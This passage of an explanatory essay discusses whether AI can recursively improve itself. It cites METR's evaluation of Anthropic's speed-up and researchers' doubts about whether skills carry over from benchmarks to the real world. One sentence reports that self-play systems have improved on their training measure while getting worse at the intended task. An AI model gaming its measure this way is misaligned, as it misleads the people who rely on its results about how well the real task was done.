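There is already some evidence for this. Patel cites METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, which spent three months inside Anthropic. METR concluded that the company was making progress on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, and that its use of AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

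But experiments in AI research are slower and less certain than a proof checker. Training a model can take weeks and a lot of money, and a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one. Improvement also has to be measured with some set of tests, and self-play has repeatedly produced systems that improved on their training measure while getting worse at the intended task. Patel's evidence concerns AI systems doing research with tools and computing power that people provide, so it supports the possibility of recursive self-improvement more than self-play.

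Some AI researchers are unsure how far AI skills carry over beyond training. In *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel asked three researchers for the most likely technical reason why superintelligence might not have transformed the world by 2036. Beren Millidge of the AI company Zyphra said AI might become extremely good at anything people can turn into a benchmark or training environment, while a gap remains between those environments and reality. He considered this unlikely because reinforcement learning already produces some general skill. John Schulman, formerly of OpenAI, said models' weaknesses in judgement and in checking their own work could keep holding research back. He noted that a model that writes far more code than a person doesn't make its user a hundred times more productive.

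The gap Millidge described is compatible with the progress Patel reports, since checkable fields would advance fastest on both accounts. Patel expects that once AI can do most AI research, the automated researchers will make so much progress that AI soon matches the best human experts at open-ended tasks too. To do that, they would need a way to tell whether a new model had become a better teacher, manager or scientist. Measuring this could take months of work with real people, even if they designed the model in an afternoon.
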